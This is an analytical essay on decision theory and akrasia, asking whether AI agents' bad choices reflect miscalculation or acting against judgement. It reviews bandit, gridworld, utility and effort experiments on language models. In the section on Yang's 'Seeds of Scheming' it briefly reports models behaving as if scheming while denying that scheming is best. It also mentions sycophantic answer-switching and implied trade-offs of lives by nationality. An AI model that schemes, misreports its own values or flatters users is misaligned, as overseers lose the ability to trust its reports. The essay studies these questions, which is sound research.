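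Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't claim to prove, that a sensible account of a human is more complex than the empty ones, because it would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is less convincing for a program as simple as the code agent. But even if the sensible account were as simple as the empty ones, simplicity would give no reason to choose it.

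The number of mistakes an agent makes depends greatly on which explanation of its behaviour the observer chooses. If the observer assumes that the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and maximises reward, none of its choices are bad, but if the observer reverses both the reward and the planner, none of the same choices are good.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They argue that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone. So behaviour can be good evidence about values, but only for an observer who already makes some assumptions of this kind.

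A common assumption is that agents choose by the softmax rule, which makes them more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. Okcu and colleagues used this rule to infer a language model's values from its choices, and the belief-action gap they report depends on it. If the code agent always judged testing better but always submitted, an observer who assumed softmax would infer that it valued submitting more, and the gap would largely disappear. Fitting one set of values to many different decisions reduces this risk, because a value that explains away one mistake may lead to wrong predictions about other decisions.

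### When the claim can fail

Refitting the agent's utilities after every act makes the wide claim true by definition, just as reading preferences directly off choices does. If the observer may choose any account that fits, they can always choose one on which the agent maximised. Suppose the code agent submits on Monday and tests on Tuesday, at the same risk. A defender of the claim can say that a faulty submission was worth 5 to the agent on Monday and −50 on Tuesday.

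The claim can fail if the utilities are fixed in advance. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and people choose first between gambles A and B, then between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
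| B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Most people prefer B to A, because B is certain. They also prefer C to D, since both will probably pay nothing and C has the larger prize. In each pair, the gamble with the larger prize is worth $9 more on average.

Let $u$ be a person's utility for money. If they prefer B to A, then

$$u(2400) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400),$$

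and taking $0.66\,u(2400)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.01\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500).$$

If they prefer C to D, then

$$0.67\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500) > 0.66\,u(0) + 0.34\,u(2400),$$

and taking $0.66\,u(0)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.01\,u(0) + 0.33\,u(2500) > 0.34\,u(2400).$$

The two results contradict each other, so no utility function for money fits both preferences. The two pairs differ only in what tickets 35 to 100 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same whichever gamble the person takes. By the independence axiom, those tickets shouldn't affect the choice.

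So some people do not maximise the expected utility of money, whatever their utilities are. A defender of the narrow claim can still say that people who choose B and C have miscalculated at least once. But this assumes that they were wrong, and people disagree about that. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people gave different answers about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

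It is also possible to choose B and C by following a consistent rule. In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory in which an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose a chance $p$ gets the weight $p^{1.3}$, and that each dollar is worth the same. A is then worth

$$0.99^{1.3} \times 2400 + 0.33^{1.3} \times 100 \approx 2393,$$

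which is less than the 2,400 for B. C is worth about 591.6 and D about 590.4. The person who prefers B and C has made no slip in applying this rule. If the rule is a reasonable one, they have made no mistake, but it is not expected utility.

### Regret, and the limits of redescription

The popular choices can be reconciled with expected utility if regret counts as part of the outcome. Someone who chooses A and draws ticket 1 gets nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain, and may bitterly regret it. Someone who draws the same ticket after choosing C has less to regret, because they would probably have got nothing anyway. "Nothing, with bitter regret" can then have a different utility from "nothing", which removes the contradiction.

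If we count each dollar as one unit of utility, A is worth 2,409 without regret. A person who feels regret worth $r$ after drawing ticket 1 values A at $2409 - 0.01r$, so they will prefer B if $r$ is more than 900. This makes the explanation testable. If a person would pay only $20 to be spared the regret, it can't plausibly explain their choices.

The danger is that someone could do this with any violation. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This cycle violates the transitivity axiom. But Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home instead of going mountaineering. If "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" are different outcomes,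 he can rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and his preferences no longer form a cycle.

Maurice's explanation is quite believable. But if he may always divide outcomes this way, no preferences can violate the transitivity axiom. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. He proposes that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could let Maurice distinguish as many outcomes as he likes, but require him to be indifferent between them when the difference gives him no good reason for a preference.

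Both proposals require judgements about which preferences are reasonable, which followers of David Hume can't easily accept because they think any consistent preferences are acceptable. James Dreier suggests that they instead test whether Maurice himself cares about the difference. If he does, he should prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, even though nobody could offer him that choice. Mamou objects that this test can reject people whose choices make sense. A woman might make the same choices as Maurice because she feels homesick in Rome whenever she knows she could have stayed at home. She would fail the test because she loves the mountains more than home in any case.

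José Luis Bermúdez has a different objection to Broome, which Buchak (2009) describes in a review of Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*. To apply Broome's principle, we must already know which preferences are rational, but a theory of rational choice is supposed to help us find that out.

Buchak adds that assessing a choice and explaining it may require different descriptions. In an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most participants preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the experimenters described the same options as 400 deaths for certain or a one-in-three chance of no deaths, most preferred the gamble. If the wording shouldn't matter, a theory for assessing these choices should treat 200 people saved and 400 dead as the same outcome, but a theory for explaining the choices has to treat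 them as different outcomes.

A defender of the wide claim needs independent evidence that the agent cared about the difference a description draws. They can't rule out a description just because it would be foolish to care about that difference, since the claim is meant to explain bad choices, and people who choose badly often care about foolish things. If the defender says that the code agent submitted because it valued "testing when it could have submitted" at only −3, they should be able to show that this value affected some other choice, or at least predict one that it will affect.

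Some philosophers limit which preferences we can attribute to an agent by how simple the preferences are and how well they fit its behaviour as a whole. This is reasonable if we already know that the agent maximises expected value. But an argument that every bad choice is an error about value can't assume this, and without that assumption, simplicity doesn't single out an agent's values.

### Acting as if it had calculated

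According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory*, the minimal claim of the standard model is that we can describe people *as if* they attached utilities to consequences. Such a description, like the one in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, can fit an agent that never calculates.

Two agents with no faults can use different methods and still make the same choice at every level of risk, $p$. The first calculates the value of submitting as $10 - 60p$ and compares it with 8, the value of testing. The second has learned a rule to submit if the risk is below one in thirty and otherwise to test. If a deadline then reduces the value of testing to 5, the first agent will submit at any risk up to one in twelve, while the second will keep to one in thirty until more training changes its rule.

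Behaviour in new situations is therefore useful evidence, as it was in the devaluation experiments with rats. It can show that an agent is not calculating from up-to-date values, but it can't quite prove that the agent is, because a longer list of rules that included one for deadlines would produce the same choices.

Suppose the second agent had learned to submit at any risk below 0.4. We could describe it as if it valued a faulty submission at 5, but no such value caused its choice, so nobody could repair the agent by correcting that value. The wide claim would correctly describe what the agent did but give a false explanation of why.

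Decision theorists disagree about what it means to assign probabilities and utilities to an agent. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which they are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they only represent the agent's preferences. Philosophers typically hold the mentalistic interpretation and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha thinks the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how agents choose, but that we need the behaviouristic one when deciding how they should choose.

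Bermúdez argues that if utility only measures preference, and preference is whatever choice reveals, utility can't explain what caused a choice. Perhaps a choice reveals a preference only when the agent's words agree with it. But then an agent that says testing is better but submits instead would have no settled preference, and would have to decide which of the two to endorse. According to Bermúdez, it couldn't decide without already having a settled preference about it.

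Thoma (2021) disagrees with him, arguing in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that even people who want to explain choices in terms of everyday psychology should interpret preference behaviourally. On this reading, the beliefs and motives that explain a choice would have to come from outside the decision theorist's model. This may suit economists, but it doesn't help someone who thinks miscalculation causes bad choices, because a miscalculation has to happen in the agent.

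### Evidence beyond choices

The agent's own statements are the easiest further evidence to get. If the code agent reports that testing is better and then submits, this favours the explanation that it judged correctly. But statements are also behaviour, and the agent may have learned to give answers people approve of. Even sincere statements can be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values.

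When the agent is a program, researchers can also examine the internal states that precede a choice. If they find one that varies with the risk of a fault and another that varies with the harm a fault would do, the agent probably didn't just follow a fixed rule. This helps because Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only what an agent does, and two agents with the same policy can differ internally. But researchers still have to make assumptions about which internal state counts as a value and whether the agent uses the information they find.

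The most direct test is to change something inside the agent and see whether its choice changes. Suppose three agents all submit when the risk is 0.2. The first values every outcome correctly but estimates the risk at a twelfth of its true value. The second knows the risk but values a faulty submission at 5. The third calculates −2 for submitting and 8 for testing, and submits anyway. Only the first will start to test if researchers correct the estimate of risk, and only the second will if they correct the value of a faulty submission.

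Neither correction affects the third agent, but the same would be true of an agent that submits by a fixed rule. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find the comparison between −2 and 8 inside the agent, or have good reason to trust what it says about its judgement. They would also have to make sure that they had changed the estimate the agent uses and not a copy that doesn't affect its choice.

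## What experiments on language models show about knowing and acting

A language model writes one small piece of text, or token, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token. When people use a language model as an agent, it usually writes out some reasoning before it names an action. Researchers can compare the reasoning with the action, change the reasoning to see whether the action changes, and repeat the choice thousands of times.

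Suppose the code agent is a language model that writes "testing is better" and then submits. It seems to have acted against its better judgement, but there are other possible explanations:

- The model gave "test" the higher probability, and a random pick landed on "submit". This can't happen at temperature zero.
- The written reasoning had no effect on the action. In that case, editing the reasoning would leave the action unchanged.
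- A second valuation, learned in training, favoured submitting, as a habit might in Haas's theory. It should affect other choices too.
- The step that selects an action simply didn't follow the judgement, although no other valuation favoured submitting.

The wide claim could survive if the model's reasoning had no effect on its choice, or if there was a second valuation, because a wrong valuation could still explain the choice. If a selection step ignored a correct judgement, something other than calculation would have contributed to the choice. The same would be true of a random pick, though that is hardly weakness of will.

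### A model that works out the right button and presses another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a game called a multi-armed bandit. The player faces a row of buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own average. The player doesn't know the averages and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. A player who keeps pressing the button that has done best so far may miss a better one they haven't tried.

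The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, gives each button $i$ the value

$$\text{UCB}_i = \bar r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

and presses the button with the highest value. Here $\bar r_i$ is the button's average reward so far, $n_i$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. For a button with an average of 0.49 after 4 of 11 presses, the bonus is about 1.09 and the value is 1.58. An untried button has an infinite value, so the algorithm tries every button once before it repeats any.

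The researchers told the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, to write down this algorithm, compute the values and act on them in 64 games. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button it calculated to have the highest value really did have the highest value, and it was correct in 87% of cases. Yet when its reasoning was correct, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. It took what they call the greedy action, pressing the button with the highest value among those it had already tried, 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64%). They call this failure to act on a correct answer the knowing-doing gap.

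Once a player has tried every button, the greedy action and the best action are the same, and the researchers counted it as the best action. So every greedy mistake must have happened while at least one button was still untried. The model was failing to press untried buttons, which should have had an infinite value, rather than ignoring its values in general.

Schmied and colleagues print one of the model's answers, generated at temperature zero. The model had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It gave blue a value of 1.17, green 1.47, and every untried button an infinite value, and said it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest value and pressed it.

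A random pick can't explain this answer, and the action matches the last thing the model wrote. The mistake is in the reasoning, because green did not have the highest value by the model's own figures. The model computed the values well enough and then compared them wrongly. Under the narrow claim, this is a faulty computation. Schmied and colleagues count having the right values as knowing, but a better judgement is a conclusion about what to do, and here the model's conclusion was wrong. One answer can't show how many of the other mistakes were like this. Finding out would require counting how often the model's written conclusion named the button it pressed.

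Something must still have made the model favour green, and a second valuation is a reasonable guess. The models were also greedy without being asked to use UCB. The two larger models tried an average of only 6.5 out of ten buttons in 50 presses, and they gave very high probabilities to buttons that had already given a reward.

The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, had a different fault. When the researchers gave it a history in which one action occurred many times, it chose that action 96% of the time, even though another action in the history had earned a higher reward. The 27B model did so 14% of the time. The small model's behaviour resembles a habit as Agnes Moors describes it, a link from a situation to a response with no value attached. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this behaviour comes from the models' original training on text.

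### What training and extra information changed

The researchers then trained the 2B and 9B models further by reinforcement learning on the same game, which strengthened successful reasoning as well as successful actions. Afterwards, both models came closer to the best possible reward, and the 2B model tried about 12% more of the buttons. Its share of copied actions fell from 70% to 35% after histories with few repetitions, but stayed high after histories with many. When the researchers added a training bonus of 1 for pressing an untried button, the share of buttons tried rose from 50% to 70%.

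Written reasoning also affected overall results, but this doesn't show that it determined any particular press. Without it, the 2B model did barely better after training than it had with reasoning before training.

These results fit the idea that the models had learned a poor valuation or habit, which better rewards partly corrected. But the figures of 87%, 58% and 21% come from the 27B model, while the fine-tuning results come from the smaller ones, so the results don't directly show that such training makes a model act on values it has computed.

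In the simplest and most revealing remedy, the researchers made the models try every button once at the start of each game. The 27B model then did almost as well as UCB. If its choices had generally not followed its judgement, it should have kept choosing badly after those first presses. It seems to choose well among buttons it has tried and to neglect the rest.

They found something similar in noughts and crosses, where a win scored 1 and a loss −1. After training, the 2B model's average score against a random opponent was 0.75 when the prompt listed the legal moves, but only 0.45 when it didn't. Here too, a good part of the model's apparent inability to act came from a lack of information about its options.

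In another test, the researchers trained the 2B model on games that UCB had played, either with the calculations written out or with the actions alone. Both versions then played about as well as UCB, so the version trained on actions alone had learned to act as if it calculated.

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues say that researchers should repeat the tests on the most advanced models. A newer model may have no trouble with this game. When a model does choose badly, researchers will probably still need to check exactly which step went wrong before concluding that it knew better.

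### Splitting a loss into two parts

A bandit player doesn't know what the buttons pay, so some of its losses are nobody's fault. Okcu and colleagues separate such losses from a failure to act on what the agent believes. Let $q(s)$ be the probability the agent gives to being in state $s$, and let $g(s,a)$ be how much it values the result of action $a$ in that state. Compared with an agent that knew the true state, its expected regret is

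$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_{a'} g(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[g(s,a)\big].$$

The best the agent can do without knowing the state is to choose the action with the highest average value, which is worth $\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_q[g(s,a')]$. Subtracting this amount and adding it back gives

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_q[g(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}_q[g(s,a)]}_{R} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\max_{a'} g(s,a')\big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_q[g(s,a')]}_{I}.$$

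$R$ is the belief-action gap. $I$ is the value of perfect information, the gain the agent could expect from learning the true state before choosing.

Suppose an agent thinks it is in one state with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. Going up is worth 1 in the likelier state and 0 in the other, while going down is worth 0 in the likelier state and 1 in the other. Going up is therefore worth 0.6 on average and going down 0.4, but the agent goes down. With perfect information it would always get 1, so its expected regret is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Of this, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 is the belief-action gap and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 is the value of perfect information. An agent that chose the best action given the same beliefs would go up and still have an expected regret of 0.4.

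Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a map printed as text. At every step it saw the whole map, reasoned about it, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions. They also made the model name a move without reasoning first, and compared the two conditions.

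| Average per decision | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The belief-action gap fell by over 40%. If the estimates are right, reasoning made the model act much more consistently with its beliefs, although those beliefs became less certain.

### How much of the gap is real

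The value estimates are the weakest part of this evidence. Okcu and colleagues fitted values to predict the model's moves, then tested them on positions they had left out of the fitting. The values predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after reasoning. Random guessing among the four available moves would get 25%. If the estimated values can't predict the model's moves, they may not be its values, and much of the gap could come from errors in the estimates.

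The researchers fitted one set of values to the moves the model made without reasoning and another to the moves it made after reasoning. A set that predicts an agent's moves better will tend to rank those moves higher, which makes the gap smaller, so the gap might also have shrunk just because the second set fitted better. The researchers warn against comparing the two percentages directly, because the model favoured some moves much more strongly when it didn't reason.

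The estimates of belief also have problems. The researchers estimated the model's belief about its location by training a probe, a small program that reads the location from the model's internal activations. On positions not used in its training, the probe named the right cell 34.8% of the time before the model reasoned and 13.1% afterward. Random guessing among the 39 cells would be right 2.6% of the time. The probe's answer was within one step of the right cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterward.

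A model given the map is unlikely to become less sure of its location by reasoning. The measured value of perfect information may have risen only because the tokens just before an answer carry less information about location, in which case the rise reflects a limit of the probe rather than a change in the model's uncertainty.

Poor probes can't easily explain the whole fall in the gap, because the gap also fell from 0.514 to 0.288 in the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was right in both conditions. But most of those decisions came from positions the probes had been trained on. In the 762 decisions from new positions, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199.

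A separate experiment on a map with four rooms gives better evidence that the model had useful information it didn't act on. Values fitted to the model's own moves predicted 45.4% of those moves. Values fitted to a perfect route planner's moves, using the same activations, predicted 96.0% of the planner's moves. The activations therefore contained nearly everything needed to find the best move, but this doesn't show that the model had found it. A fitting procedure that receives the right answers may learn to compute the best move from the activations even if the model never does.

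### Walking into a wall

In three decisions, the model tried to walk into a wall, yet it correctly answered yes when the researchers asked whether that direction was blocked. These decisions are the most striking evidence that it had the information to choose better.

These three cases look like that of the agent that computes −2 for submitting and 8 for testing and then submits. However, the researchers asked about the wall in a separate run, so the model may not have used the information when it chose its move. Similarly, a person may leave the house without turning off the oven, even though they would say it was on if asked. Aristotle would say that this person has the knowledge but isn't using it. The model's answers also didn't include the conclusion that another move was better, though that would be easy to infer. Three cases are too few to show a pattern, and the researchers selected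 these because they were failures.

The researchers can largely rule out an unlucky random pick at the final step, although they ran the model at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness. In a set of 1,276 decisions, they interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose. At the last of these points, it always favoured the move it went on to make. Randomness could still have affected its earlier reasoning.

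The interruptions also show when the model settles on a move. On average, it changed its favourite move six times before settling on one, typically about halfway through its reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where it also stated a clear conclusion, it had settled on the move before writing that conclusion, usually several hundred tokens earlier. So the stated conclusion often reports a choice the model has already made, though the earlier text may have helped it make that choice.

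At some of these points, the researchers also asked the model six questions about its surroundings: whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The model's favourite move changed 682 times, but any of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases.

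This is a problem for the view that every change for the worse comes from a false belief about the facts. But the six questions don't cover the route. A model can know where the nearest walls are and still miscalculate the shortest way to the key, a mistake that would fit the narrow claim.

### Changing the reasoning and changing the model

Okcu and colleagues tested in two ways whether changing a model's written reasoning changes its action. First, they took 396 pairs of decisions whose original moves differed and gave the model the map from one decision and part of the reasoning from the other. On average, the model gave a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that went with the map.

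The researchers then added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-favourite move was correct. In 201 cases, this was not the move the model had eventually made. In those cases, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and it switched 62.5% of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its favourite move in only 9.6% of cases.

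In this model, changing the stated judgement usually changes the choice, so the reasoning affects the action, roughly as an intellectualist would expect. This also makes it less likely that a selection step regularly ignores the judgement, though it could still do so occasionally.

Editing the model's internal activations was much less effective. The researchers edited them at the last twelve tokens before the answer, where they could predict fairly well how decided the model was. When they added a pattern associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than with a random pattern of the same size. When they replaced all the activations at those tokens with those from another decision, the model made that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

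This is a useful warning that the information probes find in a model may not drive its choice. But the edits targeted the move itself, not the model's estimate of where it was or of a move's value, so they can't distinguish a false belief from a wrong valuation.

### Whether wrong answers under pressure are weakness of will

Yang (2025), in *The Seeds of Scheming*, proposes a test of akrasia in language models. Its 132 questions include sums, common misconceptions, and facts such as the capital of France. The model first answers a plainly worded version of each question. It then answers a reworded version, a version after about 250 tokens of unrelated text, and a version with a "temptation". The temptation may be a remark that many people say London, a tempting wrong option in a multiple-choice list, or a leading question such as "It's not Paris, is it?" If the model answers the plain question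 correctly and a later version wrongly, Yang counts this as an "akratic slip".

Yang reports detailed results for three models. With rewording or distraction, at least 98% of the answers stayed correct. Under temptation, the share of correct answers that stayed correct was 96% to 97% for Qwen2.5 7B, 94% to 96% for GPT-4o-mini, and 83% to 88% for Llama 3.1 8B, depending on how Yang sampled the answers. Llama still lost 14% of its correct answers at temperature zero, so random sampling doesn't explain the loss.

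Yang calls the method "way too simplistic" and the questions too easy. A more basic problem is that a model can slip in this way without any conflict. A model that is told many people say London may treat the remark as evidence and change its answer. That would make it gullible, but its answer would still match its current judgement. Agolli counts an agent as epistemically akratic only if it holds a belief and the judgement against it at the same time, and two answers to two different prompts don't establish that.

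It is also unclear what tempts the model. Austin wanted his second helping of dessert, but nothing in the test makes "London" attractive. Yang describes the slips as involuntary, whereas weakness of will is free and intentional.

A model might be drawn to the wrong answer because it agrees with the user, which training on human approval could easily reward. This would be a second valuation, and the wide claim would cover the slip if that valuation is wrong. In Yang's tests, larger models were generally less swayed than smaller ones by the remark about what other people say, but slightly more swayed by leading questions. This makes it less likely that a single tendency to agree explains both effects.

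It would help to ask a model which answer is true right after it has answered "London", with no pressure either way. If it answers Paris, it may have known all along, although the new question could also have changed its judgement. If it answers London again, there is no sign that it acted against its judgement.

Yang also asked eleven advanced models whether scheming was the best course of action, all things considered. All of them answered no, though other researchers had observed some of them behaving as if they were scheming. Yang takes this as a strong indication of akrasia. But a model that was scheming would presumably also answer no. A model could also reject scheming in general without rejecting a particular act of scheming, just as a thief can think stealing is wrong without thinking it wrong to take these tools today.

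### Whether language models have consistent values

A gap between values and actions requires values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions and presented each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. To predict how often a model will choose $x$ over $y$, they divide the difference between the averages by the combined spread:

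$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}.$$

The predicted probability is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, then $d$ is 1 and the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, under 1% of triples formed a cycle like the one in Maurice's preferences. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. This is some evidence that the idea of an error about expected value applies to these models.

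The researchers then asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Their other answers may still have been good choices by the models' own standards. If several paintings have nearly the same utility, a model that names the second-best one loses almost no utility, and the fitted ranking may itself be wrong about which is best. Showing that these answers were bad choices would require an estimate of how much utility the models lost.

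Some critics doubt that the choices express preferences at all. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues that a model isn't expressing a preference if its choice changes when someone relabels or reorders the options. The paper reports tests of 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. Most were almost perfectly stable under new labels at some time horizons, but several model families were less stable at others, where the order of the options also affected their choices. Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options, so a model that always picks the first one comes out as indifferent. That result is fair, but a choice that depends on the order of the options still doesn't express a value after averaging.

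Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) raise a different objection in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven open-weight models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 70% of trials and B over C in 80%. If its choices came from one ranking plus the same kind of random noise on every item, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

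Mazeika and colleagues allow some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others, so their formula can also break the rule. But it can't produce a true cycle, and gpt-oss-20b did. When the model had to choose whom a runaway car should kill, it chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred killing the old woman to killing the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may have several consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Suppose it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. Two-thirds of the time it will choose A over B, and it will choose B over C and C over A just as often, though no single ranking contains a cycle. If the code agent were like this, it might write in one run that testing is better and submit in another, while following its current ranking both times. The conflict would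 appear only when someone compared the two runs.

The extra rankings needn't be values, though. On the Chawla test, gpt-oss-20b behaved as if it had about four rankings for the moral dilemmas and about two for city populations, which don't involve values. It may rely on different clues about size on different occasions. The researchers claim only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings. The choices of Gemma 4 31B, one of the newer models, also failed the test for simple noise, but a single ranking was enough for every subject except jokes. For those other subjects, something besides a mixture of rankings must be involved.

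One could avoid the problem of fit by reading utilities directly from the model's output. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model has to answer with a single token, its rule for choosing is exactly a standard economic model of choice with random noise. The utilities are the scores the model gives the possible answers before converting them into probabilities. But these scores are just the model's tendencies to choose. If we call them its values, it will always tend to choose what it values most, and the wide claim becomes true by definition, apart from the randomness in the final pick.

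People sometimes ask models to estimate someone else's values too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a person to models and asked how much that person would pay for various items, and how much the person would need to pay or receive to swap one item for another. No single utility function reproduced the answers. An agent that acted on such answers could choose badly for its user because its estimates of the user's values were inconsistent, even if its own values were consistent.

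### Preferences that don't lead to effort

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they state with the choices they make in detailed situations. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), earlier such comparisons found substantial differences. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny valuing people from one country above those from another, but its choices between outcomes implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

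Such a difference is a reason not to rely on a model's reports of its values, but weak evidence that the model acts against its judgement. The model may produce the denial because training rewarded it. Someone can also sincerely accept a general principle but judge that it doesn't apply to the case at hand, or fail to notice that it does.

Picking A or B from a list also has no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tried to remedy this by making twenty models perform the tasks they chose. This makes the choices a little more like real ones, although it is unclear whether any task has a downside for a model. The models had similar preferences, and favored explaining a concept or solving a technical problem.

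Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first measured the models' preferences among policies and among groups whose lives could be saved. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting, so the preferences were highly consistent by this measure.

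The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was one the model ranked highly in some prompts and one it ranked low in others. A panel of other models compared the results without being told which outcome each piece was written for.

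The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, not distinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. With 8,400 comparisons, random noise is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

The models weren't doing their best by default, and the judges could tell when the work improved. When the prompt urged the models to try hard, the resulting work won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped. This rules out the explanation that the results were equally good for both outcomes because the models valued both, had no reason to save effort, and so did their best for either.

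The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, so they may have had no reason to try harder. This explanation is less convincing because, when winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work written with no sponsor. The stated consequences therefore made some difference, although training to avoid harmful requests might have produced this effect automatically, without any belief that the money was real.

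If the models took the prompt seriously, they ranked one outcome above another and did nothing extra to bring it about. Davidson's second principle, that an agent who judges something better wants it more, would then fail for them. But a defender of the wide claim could say that these rankings do not govern how a model writes. Some other learned valuation, which responds to instructions and to harmful content, might do so instead.

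Zhou and Ackerman cite experiments by Slama and colleagues that fit this explanation. Models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A ranking that researchers obtain by asking a model to choose may therefore be a good guide to similar choices but not to how hard the model will work for what it chose.
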